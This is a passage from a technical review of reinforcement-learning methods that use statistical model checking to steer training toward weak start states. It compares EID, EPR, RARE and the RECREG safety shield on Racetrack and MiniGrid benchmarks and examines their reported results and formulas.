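EPR also acts faster than EID. The replay buffer in the Racetrack experiments can hold 100 million transitions, and training produces at most 11 million (110,000 episodes of up to 100 steps), so the buffer never discards anything. After the first evaluation stage, EID adds new episodes to the 10,000 from initial training and samples uniformly from all of them. In the example with three regions, the weakest region receives 58% of new episodes, but after another 10,000 episodes it accounts for only about 46% of those in the buffer. EPR instead changes the priorities of the entire buffer at once. But it can only reuse what the agent has already experienced, and it collects new experience from weak regions no faster than ordinary training does. Meerkamp began the refinement phase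 with an empty buffer, so old episodes did not dilute the effect of the new start states.

With either method, episode length affects how much the network learns from a region. Suppose the buffer contains equally many episodes from the three regions, but those from the weakest region end in a crash after 10 steps on average, while the others last 30. Under uniform replay, the weakest region supplies only 14% of the transitions drawn. EPR with c = 0.2 and α = 1 raises this to 32%, but it would be 58% if all episodes were equally long. If the weak region is far from the goal and its episodes are long, their length increases its share instead.

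Ordinary prioritised replay bases priorities on prediction error instead. Its practical advantages over EPR are that it needs no evaluation runs, can single out one difficult bend within an episode, and updates a transition's priority each time the network learns from it. But a large prediction error can come from chance alone. Suppose an action leads to a crash one time in ten, with a target value of −50, and otherwise to a state with a target value of 90. The correct Q-value is 76. Even if the network predicts exactly 76, its error is 126 after a crash and 14 after a success, so prioritised replay draws each stored crash nine times as often as each stored success.

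This over-representation of crashes makes the action look worse than it is. With priorities fully proportional to the error, the network's estimate in this example would settle at 55 instead of 76. Prioritised replay normally includes a correction that shrinks the updates from frequently drawn transitions. EPR does not need one to avoid this bias, because its priorities depend only on where an episode began, and in an MDP the outcome of an action depends only on the current state and the action. Crashes and successes after the same action therefore keep their natural proportions on average. EID has the same advantage.

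EID works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, because every training episode has to start somewhere, but EPR requires a replay buffer. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* applies both methods to deep Q-learning and to dueling deep Q-learning, whose network separately estimates how good a state is and how much better or worse each action is than average. It also tests advantage actor-critic (A2C), where one network chooses actions and another helps train it by estimating the expected return. A2C has no replay buffer and learns from newly generated episodes, so only EID applies. The constant c probably matters more in A2C than in deep Q-learning, because a region that receives no new starts contributes no episodes of its own to training, whereas a replay buffer keeps old episodes from a strong region available.

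### What a region can hide

Both methods assume that the representative's result is typical of its region. This is trivially true for the single-state regions of Racetrack, but not for the much larger regions of MiniGrid.

Suppose the middle region of the earlier example is a MiniGrid cell, and the policy succeeds with probability 0.95 when the agent faces three of the four directions but only 0.35 when it faces the fourth. The average is 0.80, which would give the region 26% of the episodes. If the representative faces one of the three good directions, the region's value is 0.95 and its share is 18%. If it faces the bad direction, the value is 0.35 and the share is 43%. The amount of training a region receives can therefore depend heavily on which state represents it.

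Choosing a new representative at each evaluation stage would make a lasting mistake less likely. With only three stages, however, the chance of never testing the bad direction would still be 42%. Even when the method identifies the region as weak, it samples start states uniformly within it, so only a quarter of the extra episodes begin with the agent facing the bad direction.

Obstacles create far more variation than directions do. On a map with 69 free cells, the agent occupies one cell and six obstacles can be placed in the other 68 in about 109 million ways. With four directions, that makes almost 440 million start states for a single region. If one arrangement in a thousand is very dangerous, a single representative start state will almost certainly not contain such an arrangement, and if the region receives 5,800 of the next 10,000 episodes, only about six of them will start with one.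 *DSMC Evaluation Stages* uses random directions and obstacle positions to start the runs for its final MiniGrid heat maps, so these maps show each region's average performance, which such rare arrangements hardly affect.

EID could also distort training when regions differ in size, because it calculates β from the original probabilities of the representatives alone, not from the total probability of each region. If one region contains four start states and another contains one, all equally likely, ordinary training begins 80% of its episodes in the larger region. EID gives both regions the same β, so if their evaluation values are also equal, each receives half the episodes. This has no effect in Racetrack.

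Smaller regions would hide fewer differences between start states, but they would require more evaluation runs. Treating each direction in MiniGrid as a separate region would require four times as many runs and would still leave the obstacle arrangements grouped together. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* suggests that physical location will be a natural basis for regions in many applications, and that the range of each state variable could otherwise be divided into intervals. With intervals, the number of regions grows quickly as variables are added. Six variables with ten intervals each produce a million regions, so one evaluation stage would need 738 million runs at 738 runs per region. The paper identifies the right region size as an open question.

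In many tasks, every episode starts in the same state, so there is no useful way to divide the start states. EID then assigns that state a probability of one whatever its evaluation value, and EPR gives every stored transition the same priority. Training proceeds as it would without evaluation, but takes longer. Having a few start states is only slightly better. Gros and colleagues show a Racetrack map with two start cells in one corner. EID could move episodes from one cell to the other, but it could not start an episode at a difficult bend halfway to the goal. RARE can, because it restarts episodes from states that the agent visited earlier. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) applies a similar idea to board games, restarting training from stored positions where the agent's evaluation differed most from the outcome of the game.

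### Overriding actions instead of redirecting practice

Estimates of failure probability can also control what the agent does during training. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy to earn reward and, at the same time, a backup policy to avoid violating a safety rule. Whenever the task policy proposes an action, RECREG estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate is below a set limit, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses one.

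The rule can depend on earlier events as well as the current state. In one experiment with the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. To check such rules, RECREG combines the state of the task with a small automaton that records how much of a possible violation has already occurred.

The limits for the individual steps add up to at most ε, the total violation probability that the designer permits. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the probability of ever violating the rule is then at most ε, whatever the task policy proposes. The proof requires that the backup policy's risk is below ε from every start state and that every check is correct.

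RECREG checks actions differently depending on what information it has about the task. In its exact mode, it has all the transition probabilities and can enforce the limit from the first training episode. In its model-based mode, it estimates them from experience and applies exact or statistical model checking to the resulting model. This mode is the closest to DSMC, although DSMC simulates the task itself rather than a learned approximation. The model-free mode learns the probability of a violation directly, much as Q-learning learns expected returns. For tasks with images or many variables, Goodall and Belardinelli train a neural network to model the task and simulate possible futures with it.

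Without known transition probabilities, the guarantee requires a great deal of experience. In the model-based mode, the number of visits needed to every combination of state and action grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A||S|/δ)

where H is the number of steps within which a risky action must reveal its danger, ε′ is the permitted error in the risk estimate, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. For a small task with 100 states, 4 actions, H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 900 million visits per combination, before an unspecified constant factor. These visits include dangerous actions, so the proof gives no protection while the agent is still learning what is dangerous.

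The experimental results look much better than this worst-case bound. Goodall and Belardinelli report that RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all of a set of small tasks, and fell short mainly in those with more states. In exact mode, it achieved a safety probability of 0.997 in a simplified Pacman game, against a required 0.99. In a media-streaming task it achieved 0.951 ± 0.009, slightly below the required 0.96.

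In Racetrack at 50% noise, such strict control might prevent the car from ever moving in a narrow, winding corridor. A stationary car is safe as long as it does not accelerate. If it tries to move towards a wall with f free cells in front of it, it crashes when the acceleration works and the next f braking attempts all fail, which has a probability of 0.5^(f+1). With ε = 0.05 divided equally over 100 steps, the limit for each step is 0.0005, so RECREG would allow the car to start moving only with at least ten free cells ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that equal division is usually too cautious, and also describe a method that deducts only the immediate risk of each step from the total. The first action could then use the full limit of 0.05 and would need only four free cells.

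Estimation errors affect the two approaches differently. If EID overestimates a region's goal probability, the agent gets too little practice there until the next evaluation. If RECREG underestimates the risk of an action, the agent may crash immediately, and if it overestimates the risk, it blocks an action that may be necessary to reach the goal. RECREG also records a value of zero for each blocked action so that the task policy learns to stop proposing it. An incorrect block therefore affects later learning until the estimate improves.

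EID is likely to cause more crashes during training, because it starts more episodes where the policy often fails. Gros and colleagues describe the similar approach in RARE as "risk-confronting exploration" and argue that an agent that avoids apparently unsafe states may stay away from areas that are in fact safe. This argument is reasonable in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but it does not apply to an agent that learns on a real vehicle. Gros and colleagues also propose combining risk-confronting exploration with risk avoidance. They would use experience from dangerous states in simulation to learn a model of the task, which could then override risky actions once the agent is in use.

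## What the Racetrack and MiniGrid experiments found

Three studies from Saarland University tested EID and EPR between 2020 and 2023: Meerkamp's thesis, the 2021 conference paper, and its extended journal version, *DSMC Evaluation Stages*. Meerkamp co-wrote both papers, so the three studies are steps in one project, not independent tests. In all three, extra training where the agent performed poorly helped in the difficult parts of complicated maps but changed little on simple maps.

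| | 2020 thesis | 2021 paper | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Five Racetrack maps | Three Racetrack maps | The same three maps and one MiniGrid map |
| Learning algorithms | Deep Q-learning | Deep Q-learning | Deep Q-learning, dueling deep Q-learning, A2C |
| Compared with | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, prioritised replay | Ordinary training, and prioritised replay for deep Q-learning |
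| Evaluation measure | Goal probability | Return or goal probability | Return or goal probability |
| Reported result | Average of ten trainings | Average of several trainings | Best of several trainings |

The noise was 10% on Maze and on a thesis map called Narrow Alley, and 50% on the other Racetrack maps. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each in Racetrack and 128 each in MiniGrid.

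### Gains in the difficult regions

Only the thesis gives exact figures for every map. The two papers show most of their results as bar charts and heat maps.

Meerkamp started from one ordinarily trained agent and continued its training with three methods: more ordinary training, the early form of EID, which lacked the constant c, and EID combined with EPR's replay priorities. Each round consisted of a DSMC analysis and 1,000 training episodes, and the thesis mentions a cycle of 100 rounds.

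Meerkamp repeated this with ten random seeds. From each training, he selected the version of the agent with the highest average goal probability and retested it with 26,492 new runs per cell. This removed the upward bias from selecting the highest estimate, and the averages tended to fall slightly. He applied the same analyses and selection to agents with ordinary training, so every method had equally many chances to produce a good version.

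The table shows the resulting goal probabilities. Meerkamp chose the difficult cells by hand. They include dead ends and, on most maps, the starting area. The last column gives the highest goal probability any policy could achieve, which he calculated by exact model checking.

| Map | Cells | Ordinary | EID | EID and EPR | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-big | All | 95.8% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
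| Barto-big | Difficult | 90.3% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 97.1% |
| Ring | All | 93.2% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 98.2% |
| Ring | Difficult | 87.8% | 89.3% | 88.9% | 96.5% |
| Narrow Alley | All | 97.4% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Narrow Alley | Difficult | 32.9% | 74.1% | 75.4% | 79.8% |
| River | All | 82.0% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 96.7% |
| River | Difficult | 46.1% | 58.1% | 60.4% | 89.2% |
| Maze | All | 87.1% | 93.0% | 92.1% | 97.4% |
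| Maze | Difficult | 59.8% | 86.5% | 84.8% | 96.0% |

The gains in the difficult cells range from less than one percentage point on Barto-big to more than 40 on Narrow Alley, partly because ordinary training left little to improve on Barto-big. The new methods also differed in how much of the gap between ordinary training and the best possible result they closed. They closed about 90% of it on Narrow Alley and about 70% on Maze, but only about 30% on River, where the gap was 43 points.

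The difficult region in Narrow Alley is a shortcut so tight that the car has to brake to a stop after almost every move. From the middle, the best policy must brake successfully five times in a row. Each attempt fails with probability 0.1, so the car gets through with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The correct actions are easy to learn because most of the others lead straight into a wall. However, the shortcut has only a few cells, and many episodes that start there end after a single action. With uniform start states, the replay buffer therefore contains almost no experience from the shortcut, and the agent keeps forgetting what it has learned about it. EID can repair this kind of weakness because it supplies the missing experience.

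On River, by contrast, the difficult cells have no obvious best action. The agent can reach the goal in several ways, and it is hard to learn which is safest. More practice seems to help less with this problem than with a lack of experience.

Both papers report that the variance of return between map cells fell when the evaluation stages measured return. The 2021 paper reports a reduction of up to about 50% on Maze and River, but no clear difference on Barto-big. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports a reduction of up to about 40%, again clearest on Maze. A 40% reduction in variance is a reduction of about 23% in standard deviation. Average return also rose slightly. When the evaluation stages measured goal probability, its average rose on Maze and River but not on Barto-big.

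A lower variance does not prove that weak cells improved, because variance also falls when strong cells get worse. In the thesis, EID slightly reduced the variance of goal probability on Barto-big, but the average also fell slightly. The evidence is much stronger on Maze, where EID reduced the standard deviation between cells from about 15 percentage points to 5 and the average rose by almost 6 points.

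### Where the extra training went

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* includes heat maps of River that show how often the agent trained on states from each cell. With ordinary deep Q-learning, the counts are fairly even, except that they are higher in the dead end, only because the car has to turn around there. With EID and EPR, the counts are concentrated in the difficult parts of the map. The counts for EPR presumably include replayed transitions, since EPR does not change where episodes start.

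These heat maps confirm that both methods move training to the intended places, and the paper concludes that this caused the improvement. That is plausible, but the evaluation stages may not have been necessary. The dead end in River is obviously difficult, and a fixed rule that starts a third of all episodes there might have worked as well. None of the three studies compared EID with such a rule. Evaluation stages would be more valuable in a task where nobody can tell in advance which start states are difficult.

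Meerkamp's heat maps also show why changing the start states sometimes has little effect. On a small map called Barto-small, every episode starting in the left-hand area must pass through the same few cells to reach the goal. The agent drew transitions from the most frequently used cells around 300,000 times during training, and EID changed the counts by only a few thousand. The average goal probability was 92.7% with ordinary training and 92.8% with EID, out of a possible 95.4%.

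Training can also be too concentrated. On Maze, the combined method drew experience very heavily from the difficult cells, while EID alone spread training over almost the whole map and did better, even in the difficult cells. Meerkamp suspects that the agent with the combined method no longer practised the rest of the route enough. An episode that starts in a far corner of Maze has a long way to go after leaving it, so poor driving elsewhere also lowers the corner's goal probability. The combined method was slightly better than EID in the difficult cells of Barto-big, Narrow Alley and River, and slightly worse on Ring.

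### Other learning algorithms and MiniGrid

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* tests dueling deep Q-learning on only one Racetrack map, Maze, because ordinary deep Q-learning already did well on the other two. Average return and goal probability over the whole map were about the same with and without evaluation stages, but both were clearly higher with them in the selected difficult regions.

If the overall average looks unchanged, gains in the difficult regions may have come at the expense of other cells, or the regions may be too small for their gains to visibly affect the average. Suppose the difficult regions make up 10% of the map and their goal probability rises by 10 points. If nothing else changes, the overall average rises by one point, which is hard to see in a bar chart. If the other cells lose about 1.1 points each, the average does not change. The published averages cannot distinguish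 between these two cases.

A2C improved with EID but remained weak. On Maze, the ordinary A2C agent drove perfectly from cells near the goal line but never found the goal from most of the others. With EID, it could reach the goal from a larger part of the map, though still not from most of it. EID clearly improved the goal probability on Barto-big but barely improved it on River. Deep Q-learning showed no such gain on Barto-big. A2C's gain there suggests that the map's simple structure does not in itself prevent EID from helping, and that deep Q-learning already performed too well there to improve much.

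According to the paper, A2C performed poorly because the reward is zero at almost every step, which suits this kind of algorithm badly. EID can do little about this when the agent fails almost everywhere. If the agent always succeeds from 20% of the cells and never from the rest, EID with c = 0.2 reduces the share of episodes that start in the solved cells from 20% to 4%. The other cells already received 80% of the episodes, so each of them gets only a fifth more than before. EID also gives all the unsolved cells the same weight, including those so far from the goal that the agent has almost no chance of reaching it.

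In MiniGrid, both methods improved deep Q-learning over the whole grid, most of all in the narrow passages and the cells furthest from the goal. Results with dueling deep Q-learning were mixed. When the evaluation stages measured return, the heat maps of all methods looked similar. EPR's looked slightly worse than that of ordinary training, although EPR's average return was slightly higher. When the evaluation stages measured goal probability, EPR improved the overall average, while EID slightly lowered it. The paper reports better results in the selected regions here too, especially with EPR.

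### Losses outside the difficult regions

EID's slightly lower average in MiniGrid means that some cells became worse. The thesis has a clearer example on Barto-big, where EID raised the average goal probability of the difficult cells by 0.6 points but lowered the average over all cells by 0.06 points, so the remaining cells must have become worse on average. A difference this small could be due to chance, since Meerkamp does not report how much the ten trainings varied. He describes both new methods as slightly worse than ordinary training on this map, but his figures show this only for EID.

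His heat maps show that the losses on Barto-big are near the goal. EID starts few episodes there because the goal probability is already high. Episodes that start further away pass through the area, but the final stretch is straight and the car crosses it at high speed, skipping many cells. The agent therefore gets little practice starting from those cells. Both new methods also did slightly worse on River in the easy cells just before the goals.

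From some cells on the Ring map, the car only has to accelerate once, diagonally, to reach the goal. Noise can delay its start but not change its direction, so the best possible probability of reaching the goal is 1. Agents trained ordinarily or with EID achieved this along both of the map's diagonals, but agents trained with the combined method did not achieve it on the upper one. Such side effects are a known risk when one network chooses the actions for every cell.

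The most serious loss occurred on Narrow Alley, where the agent failed to reach the goal from two cells on the easy route in one of the ten trainings with the combined method. Meerkamp explains that an agent occasionally chooses to stand still at the start, which leaves the car in the same state. The network then chooses the same action again, so the car never moves and the goal probability from that cell is 0. The heat map averages all ten trainings, so these two cells look only somewhat weaker than their neighbours. They also lie outside the difficult region, where the combined method had raised the average goal probability from 33% to 75%.

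None of the three studies reports worst-region success, the lowest goal probability on the map. A safety assessment would need this figure for each trained agent, because averaging the agents' heat maps first can hide a complete failure if the agents fail in different cells.

### Best results and chosen maps

Reinforcement learning can give quite different results with different random seeds. The 2021 paper therefore averages over several training runs, but *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports the best result and does not state the number of runs.

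Comparing methods by their best result favours those whose results vary a lot between trainings. Suppose two methods reach an average goal probability of 85%, but the standard deviation between trainings is 1 point for the first and 4 points for the second. The best of five trainings will average about 86% for the first method and about 90% for the second. Someone who can train only once would have no reason to prefer the second method, and it would be the worse choice for a safety-critical task.

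Reporting the best result could also understate the benefit of evaluation stages. If they mainly prevent bad training runs, the best run will look much the same with and without them. This might be one reason the reduction in variance was smaller in 2023 than in 2021. Another possible reason is the constant c that the 2023 version added to EID, which makes EID concentrate training less strongly. The published results are not enough to compare the two explanations.

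The thesis is more informative here because it averages ten trainings, but all ten continued from the same initial agent. They show how much the later training varies, but not whether the methods would work equally well from a different starting point. If the initial agent had already learned the dead ends, for example, EID would have had less to improve.

The choice of maps also affects the results. Meerkamp first tried Barto-small, where EID made almost no difference. He then built Narrow Alley, River and Maze, whose difficulty varies much more from place to place, and used high noise to make differences between the methods easier to see. This is a sensible way to test whether a method can work at all, but it does not show how often practical tasks have such isolated difficult regions. On the two older maps in the table, the gains were small.

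The authors also selected the difficult regions themselves. If they had chosen regions where one ordinary agent did badly, almost any other agent would probably have done better there, because part of the first agent's weakness would have been chance. This is unlikely to explain the large gains, because the selected regions on Maze and River are mainly dead ends, which are visibly difficult on the map, and ordinary training still did badly in them when Meerkamp averaged over ten trainings.

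The 2023 experiments may have understated how well prioritised replay can perform. They used full prioritisation (α = 1), and the paper's description does not include the usual correction for the method's bias towards chance outcomes such as rare crashes. The comparison with ordinary deep Q-learning does not have this problem, and the authors tuned the rewards to suit deep Q-learning.

### Time spent on evaluation

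All three studies compared the methods at equal numbers of training episodes, without counting the evaluation runs. In the thesis, ordinary training at least included the same DSMC analyses as the other methods, but in *DSMC Evaluation Stages* it included none.

In Meerkamp's measurements, one analysis of Maze took 447,228 runs and about 230 seconds on a 12-core processor, while the 1,000 training episodes that followed took about 40 seconds. On the smaller Barto-small map, 50 analyses took 25 minutes and 50,000 training episodes took 17 minutes. The combined method also needed time to update the replay priorities, which reached about two minutes per round when the buffer was fullest. Meerkamp had not yet tried to speed up this step.

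The 2023 experiments had only ten evaluation stages in 110,000 episodes, so evaluation took a smaller share of the time. At the speeds measured in the thesis, ten stages on Maze would take about 38 minutes. Ordinary training could run about 57,500 more episodes in that time, extending its training by about half. But the extra episodes might not have helped much. In the thesis, ordinary training ran for as long as the other methods, well past the point where its learning curve levelled off, and still reached only 60% in the difficult cells of Maze. Neither paper reports a comparison at equal computing time.

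Evaluating less often saves time, but the results can become outdated before the next evaluation. Meerkamp shows four heat maps of an agent with ordinary training, taken 1,000 episodes apart, in which the goal probability of individual cells changes quickly. He concludes that intervals longer than 1,000 episodes are not ideal. The intervals in the 2023 experiments were ten times as long, so EID and EPR probably spent part of each interval on cells that were no longer weak. This may have reduced their benefit, but none of the studies varied only the interval.

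Later work at Saarland has extended the approach instead of repeating these experiments. RARE followed in 2025. In a bachelor's thesis on that method, Scherer (2025) notes that it had so far proved effective only in tasks with discrete states. A grid provides a ready-made list of start states to test, but a real car's position and speed vary continuously, so no such list exists.

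## Low success compared with room for improvement

A region can have a low goal probability because the policy handles it badly or because no policy could do much better there. EID starts more episodes in regions with low evaluation values, whatever the reason for them. In the difficult cells of Narrow Alley, EID's agents achieved a goal probability of 74%, where the maximum possible is 80%. EID allocates episodes to these cells according to the full 26% failure probability, although more training could reduce it by only about 6 percentage points.

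Evaluation regret measures only the part that training could remove. Gros and colleagues, who introduced it with RARE, define the regret of a state s as

R(s) = E*(s) − E(s)

where E(s) is the evaluation value of the current policy and E*(s) is the value that the best possible policy would achieve from the same state.

Suppose the policy reaches the goal from state A with probability 0.58, and the best possible policy would reach it with probability 0.60. From state B, the policy succeeds with probability 0.75, and the best possible is 0.95. EID gives A more training because its goal probability is lower. A method based on regret gives B more training because the success probability could rise by 0.20 from B but only by 0.02 from A.

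| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Current goal probability | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Best possible goal probability | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Share of episodes under EID (c = 0.2) | 58% | 42% |
| Evaluation regret | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Share in proportion to regret | 9% | 91% |
| Share in proportion to regret + 0.2 | 35% | 65% |

The last row adds the same constant as EID because RARE also uses a minimum priority of 0.2. The constant levels the priorities more here than in EID, since a state's regret is never larger than its distance from a perfect result.

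If A and B were the only regions, worst-region success would be 0.58, and training could raise it to 0.60 at most. Concentrating training on B would improve the average but leave the worst region almost unchanged. Anyone who needed a goal probability of 0.70 from every start state would have to change the task, for example by no longer allowing episodes to start in A. A low maximum therefore matters in a safety assessment, even though it is no reason to train more. Regret measures how much a state could gain, but not how many episodes that would take.

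### Restoring states the agent has visited

EID can choose only among the task's own start states. *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart* (Müller, 2022) demonstrates this limitation on the River map by letting episodes begin only on the starting line. The agent trained mostly on the leftmost part of the map, performed badly elsewhere, and reached the goal from the starting line only 80% of the time.

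Müller's solution is state restoration. The agent stores some of the states it visits, and later episodes begin from them. He tested four rules for choosing these states:

- The random rule picks from all visited states.
- The crash rule takes the state five steps before a crash.
- The value rule looks for the largest drops in the network's estimate of the return from one step to the next.
- The novelty rule prefers states unlike those the agent has seen often.

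The crash and value rules mostly chose states on the direct route to the goal, which suggests that agents make their fatal mistakes there. The novelty rule chose almost the opposite set. When Müller also required a large enough minimum distance between stored states, the choice of rule made little difference to performance.

In early experiments, agents that trained too much from restored states forgot how to drive from the starting line. Müller therefore introduced a balance, ψ, which is the average evaluation value of the original start states, limited to the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Restored states have weight ψ and original start states have weight 1 − ψ, so the worse an agent does at the original task, the more it practises it. Without the lower limit, an agent that never reaches the goal would have a ψ of zero and would never start from the restored states that could help it.

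The clearest result came from Hansen-bigger, the map with the longest route. Agents trained with ordinary deep Q-learning or prioritised replay did not learn to reach the goal line there, but under each of the four rules, the best agents reached it with high probability. An agent that restarts halfway along the track has less distance to cover before its first positive reward.

Across three maps and four rules, Müller's extension of EID beat deep Q-learning in 9 of 12 comparisons, and his extension of EPR beat prioritised replay in 10 of 12. Chance could account for both results, because for each rule he compared the best agent from 20 trainings (four distance settings with five random seeds each) with the best from only five ordinary trainings. If all the methods were equally good, the best of the 25 agents would come from the larger group 80% of the time, or in nine or ten of 12 comparisons.

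Without Hansen-bigger, the counts fall to 5 of 8 and 6 of 8, which is no better than chance. The size of the gains on Maze is somewhat stronger evidence. All four versions of extended EPR improved on prioritised replay there, by up to 15%, whereas extended EID gained about 3%, and only with the value and novelty rules.

Müller also combined restored states with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps and has no replay buffer. Even with 400,000 episodes instead of 100,000, these agents reached the goal from the starting line only on River, and not reliably. He suspects most of them settled on driving straight because learning to take bends would at first have caused more crashes.

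### RARE step by step

RARE combines restored states with regret. It has two variants, RAREID and RAREPR, which build on EID and EPR.

To start each training episode, RAREID draws a state from the original start states and the archive of visited states, with higher probabilities for states with more regret. RAREPR uses an original start state half the time and otherwise picks a state uniformly from the archive. The simulator then restores the chosen state, and the agent acts from there as in ordinary deep Q-learning.

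RARE next scores the states visited in the episode to decide which are worth keeping. It can use either of two tests. The value test compares the network's estimates for two consecutive states:

|V(s) − (V(s′) + r)|

Here V is the estimated return, s′ is the state that followed s, and r is the reward for moving from s to s′. If the network estimates a return of 60 from s and the car then crashes for a reward of −20, the difference is 80, and s is a strong candidate for the archive. As with ordinary prioritised replay, a large difference can also come from bad luck.

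The novelty test uses two additional neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, so its output for each state is arbitrary but fixed. The second is trained on the states the agent encounters to predict that output. Its predictions become accurate only for familiar kinds of state, so a large error indicates a state that the agent has rarely seen.

Before each evaluation, RARE merges the new states with the old archive and cuts the result to a fixed size, about a quarter of the number of usable map cells. One strategy groups similar states and keeps the highest-scoring state from each group. The other starts with the highest-scoring state and repeatedly adds the state furthest from its nearest neighbour in the archive. It covers the map well but ignores the scores after the first choice.

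DSMC then estimates the evaluation value of every archived state and every original start state. RARE converts these values into estimated regrets and updates the priorities for the next 10,000 episodes. RAREPR sets replay priorities as EPR does, but from regret. Both variants apply Müller's balance ψ between original and archived states.

### Estimating regret from past results

The regret formula needs E*, the value of the best possible policy, which is normally unknown. Gros and colleagues replace it with the best value that any nearby state has achieved in an earlier evaluation stage, an idea they adapt from Jiang and others' work on choosing training environments. The estimate is

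R̂(s) = E_best(s) − E(s)

If RARE has never evaluated a state near s, it sets E_best to 1, so s starts with the same priority as it would under a method without regret.

This estimate works well for detecting forgetting. If a state's goal probability was 0.90 at one stage and is 0.70 at the next, the estimated regret is 0.20, and the agent returns to practise there. The estimate also keeps the agent from returning indefinitely to restored states from which it cannot succeed. For example, the archive may include a state in which a car is travelling towards a wall too fast for any action to save it. The goal probability there is 0, so a method based only on low values would give the state top priority for as long as it stayed in the archive. RARE does so for only one interval, after which the best earlier value is also 0 and so is the estimated regret.

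However, the same rule can neglect a state that could improve but has not yet. Suppose a state has a goal probability of 0.30 at its first evaluation and could reach 0.95. Its first estimated regret is 0.70, so it gets plenty of training. If this raises its goal probability only to 0.35, the next estimate is 0.30 − 0.35, or −0.05, although the true regret is still 0.60. The state now ranks below one that has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80. Only the minimum priority, or a better result from a nearby state, keeps some training there. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to improve the worst region, because the rule cannot distinguish a region that has always been bad from one that cannot improve.

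Nearby states can also distort the estimated room for improvement, because RARE measures distance between numerical descriptions of states, such as position and velocity. In Maze, two cells on opposite sides of a wall are close by this measure, but one may be a few steps from the goal and the other at the end of a long dead end. The easy cell's result then makes the difficult cell appear to have more room for improvement than it does. Gros and colleagues suggest learning a different description of states, which they expect to improve the estimate of the highest achievable value.

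Sampling error adds a further bias. An overestimate can remain the "best value seen" for the rest of training, while an underestimate of the current value is replaced at the next evaluation. Suppose a state's true goal probability stays at 0.80 throughout training. The table shows the average highest estimate, first over nine evaluations of this state alone and then over nine evaluations of five neighbouring states with the same true value.

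| Runs per evaluation | Highest of 9 estimates | Highest of 45 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 738 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

With 738 runs, the error is 0.02 or 0.03, which is small compared with state B's regret of 0.20 but at least as large as state A's regret. With 50 runs, noise alone produces an apparent regret of about 0.1. The bias is largest for states with a goal probability near one half and for states with many evaluated neighbours. Using the lower end of a confidence interval for the best value, instead of the estimate, would reduce this bias.

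In Racetrack, one could check this directly by calculating the best possible goal probabilities, as Meerkamp did, but Gros and colleagues do not compare their estimated regrets with exact ones.

### The printed sampling formula

RAREID converts estimated regrets into start probabilities. In the published formula, the probability of starting in an original start state s is

p(s) = (1 − ψ) · (R̂(s) + c) / Σ (1 − R̂(s′) + c)

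where c is the minimum priority and the sum covers all original and archived states s′. For an archived state, ψ replaces 1 − ψ.

The numerator rises with regret, but the terms in the denominator fall as regret rises, so the probabilities do not add up to one. For states A and B, the numerators are 0.22 and 0.40, while the denominator is 1.18 + 1.00 = 2.18. Leaving ψ aside, the probabilities would be 0.10 and 0.18, which total 0.28. If the denominator were the sum of the numerators, 0.22 + 0.40, the probabilities would be 0.35 and 0.65.

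The mismatch is probably a slip in adapting the older formula. In Müller's thesis, the numerator and denominator both contain 1 − E + c. Replacing 1 − E with R̂ gives the numerator of the RARE formula, and replacing only E with R̂ gives its denominator. The 2024 workshop paper by Gros and colleagues has the same mismatch. The mismatch may not have affected the experiments, because the denominator is the same for every state, so it does not change their relative probabilities. A program that rescales the values to add up to one would produce the intended preference for high regret.

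How a program rescales the values matters more for ψ, which is supposed to protect the original task. Suppose there are two original start states and 127 archived states, all with the same regret, and ψ is at its minimum of 0.2 because the agent does badly at the original task. If the program rescales all the values together, only about 6% of episodes start in the two original states. If it divides each group by its own sum, 80% do. Scaling each group separately protects the original task as intended, but the published formula uses a single sum over both groups. RAREPR avoids this problem when choosing start states because it always uses the original ones for half of its episodes.

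Gros and colleagues also rescale the regrets to run from 0 to 1, but they don't state which values become 0 and 1. If the theoretical limits, −1 and 1, become 0 and 1, states A and B have rescaled regrets of 0.51 and 0.60, and with c = 0.2 they receive 47% and 53% of the episodes. If the lowest and highest regrets found become 0 and 1, and A and B are the only states, the shares are 14% and 86%. Anyone reproducing the method would need the original program to find out which values were used.

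### RARE's results

Gros and colleagues compared RARE with deep Q-learning, prioritised replay and Go-Explore. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and others published in 2021, also restores visited states, but it gives priority to those it has visited least often. As Müller describes it, the basic version explores from these states with random actions and then trains a policy on the best routes found. Training starts near the end of a route and moves the starting point back step by step. Go-Explore chooses states without first testing how well the current policy performs from them.

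The paper gives exact figures for one illustrated Racetrack map, where the car starts in one of two cells in a corner.

| Method | Goal probability |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 0.50 |
| Go-Explore | 0.65 |
| RARE | 0.74 |

Heat maps show that deep Q-learning explored too little of the map, while RARE concentrated its updates more systematically than Go-Explore did. RARE still failed to reach the goal in about a quarter of the runs. The paper does not give the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal on this map, so it is unclear how many of these failures more training could have prevented.

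In the bar charts for the other maps, RARE's return on River was roughly equal to that of the other methods, apart from an outlier by Go-Explore. On Maze and Hansen-bigger, both variants of RARE had higher returns and goal probabilities than all three competing methods. This matches Müller's finding that restored states help most when the route to the goal is long or full of dead ends.

The MiniGrid task, which has about 30 billion states, was harder than the one in the earlier studies. The agent starts in the top left corner and must open a door in the middle of the grid and avoid obstacles that move. Deep Q-learning and prioritised replay never found the goal. Go-Explore did, and both variants of RARE performed clearly better than Go-Explore.

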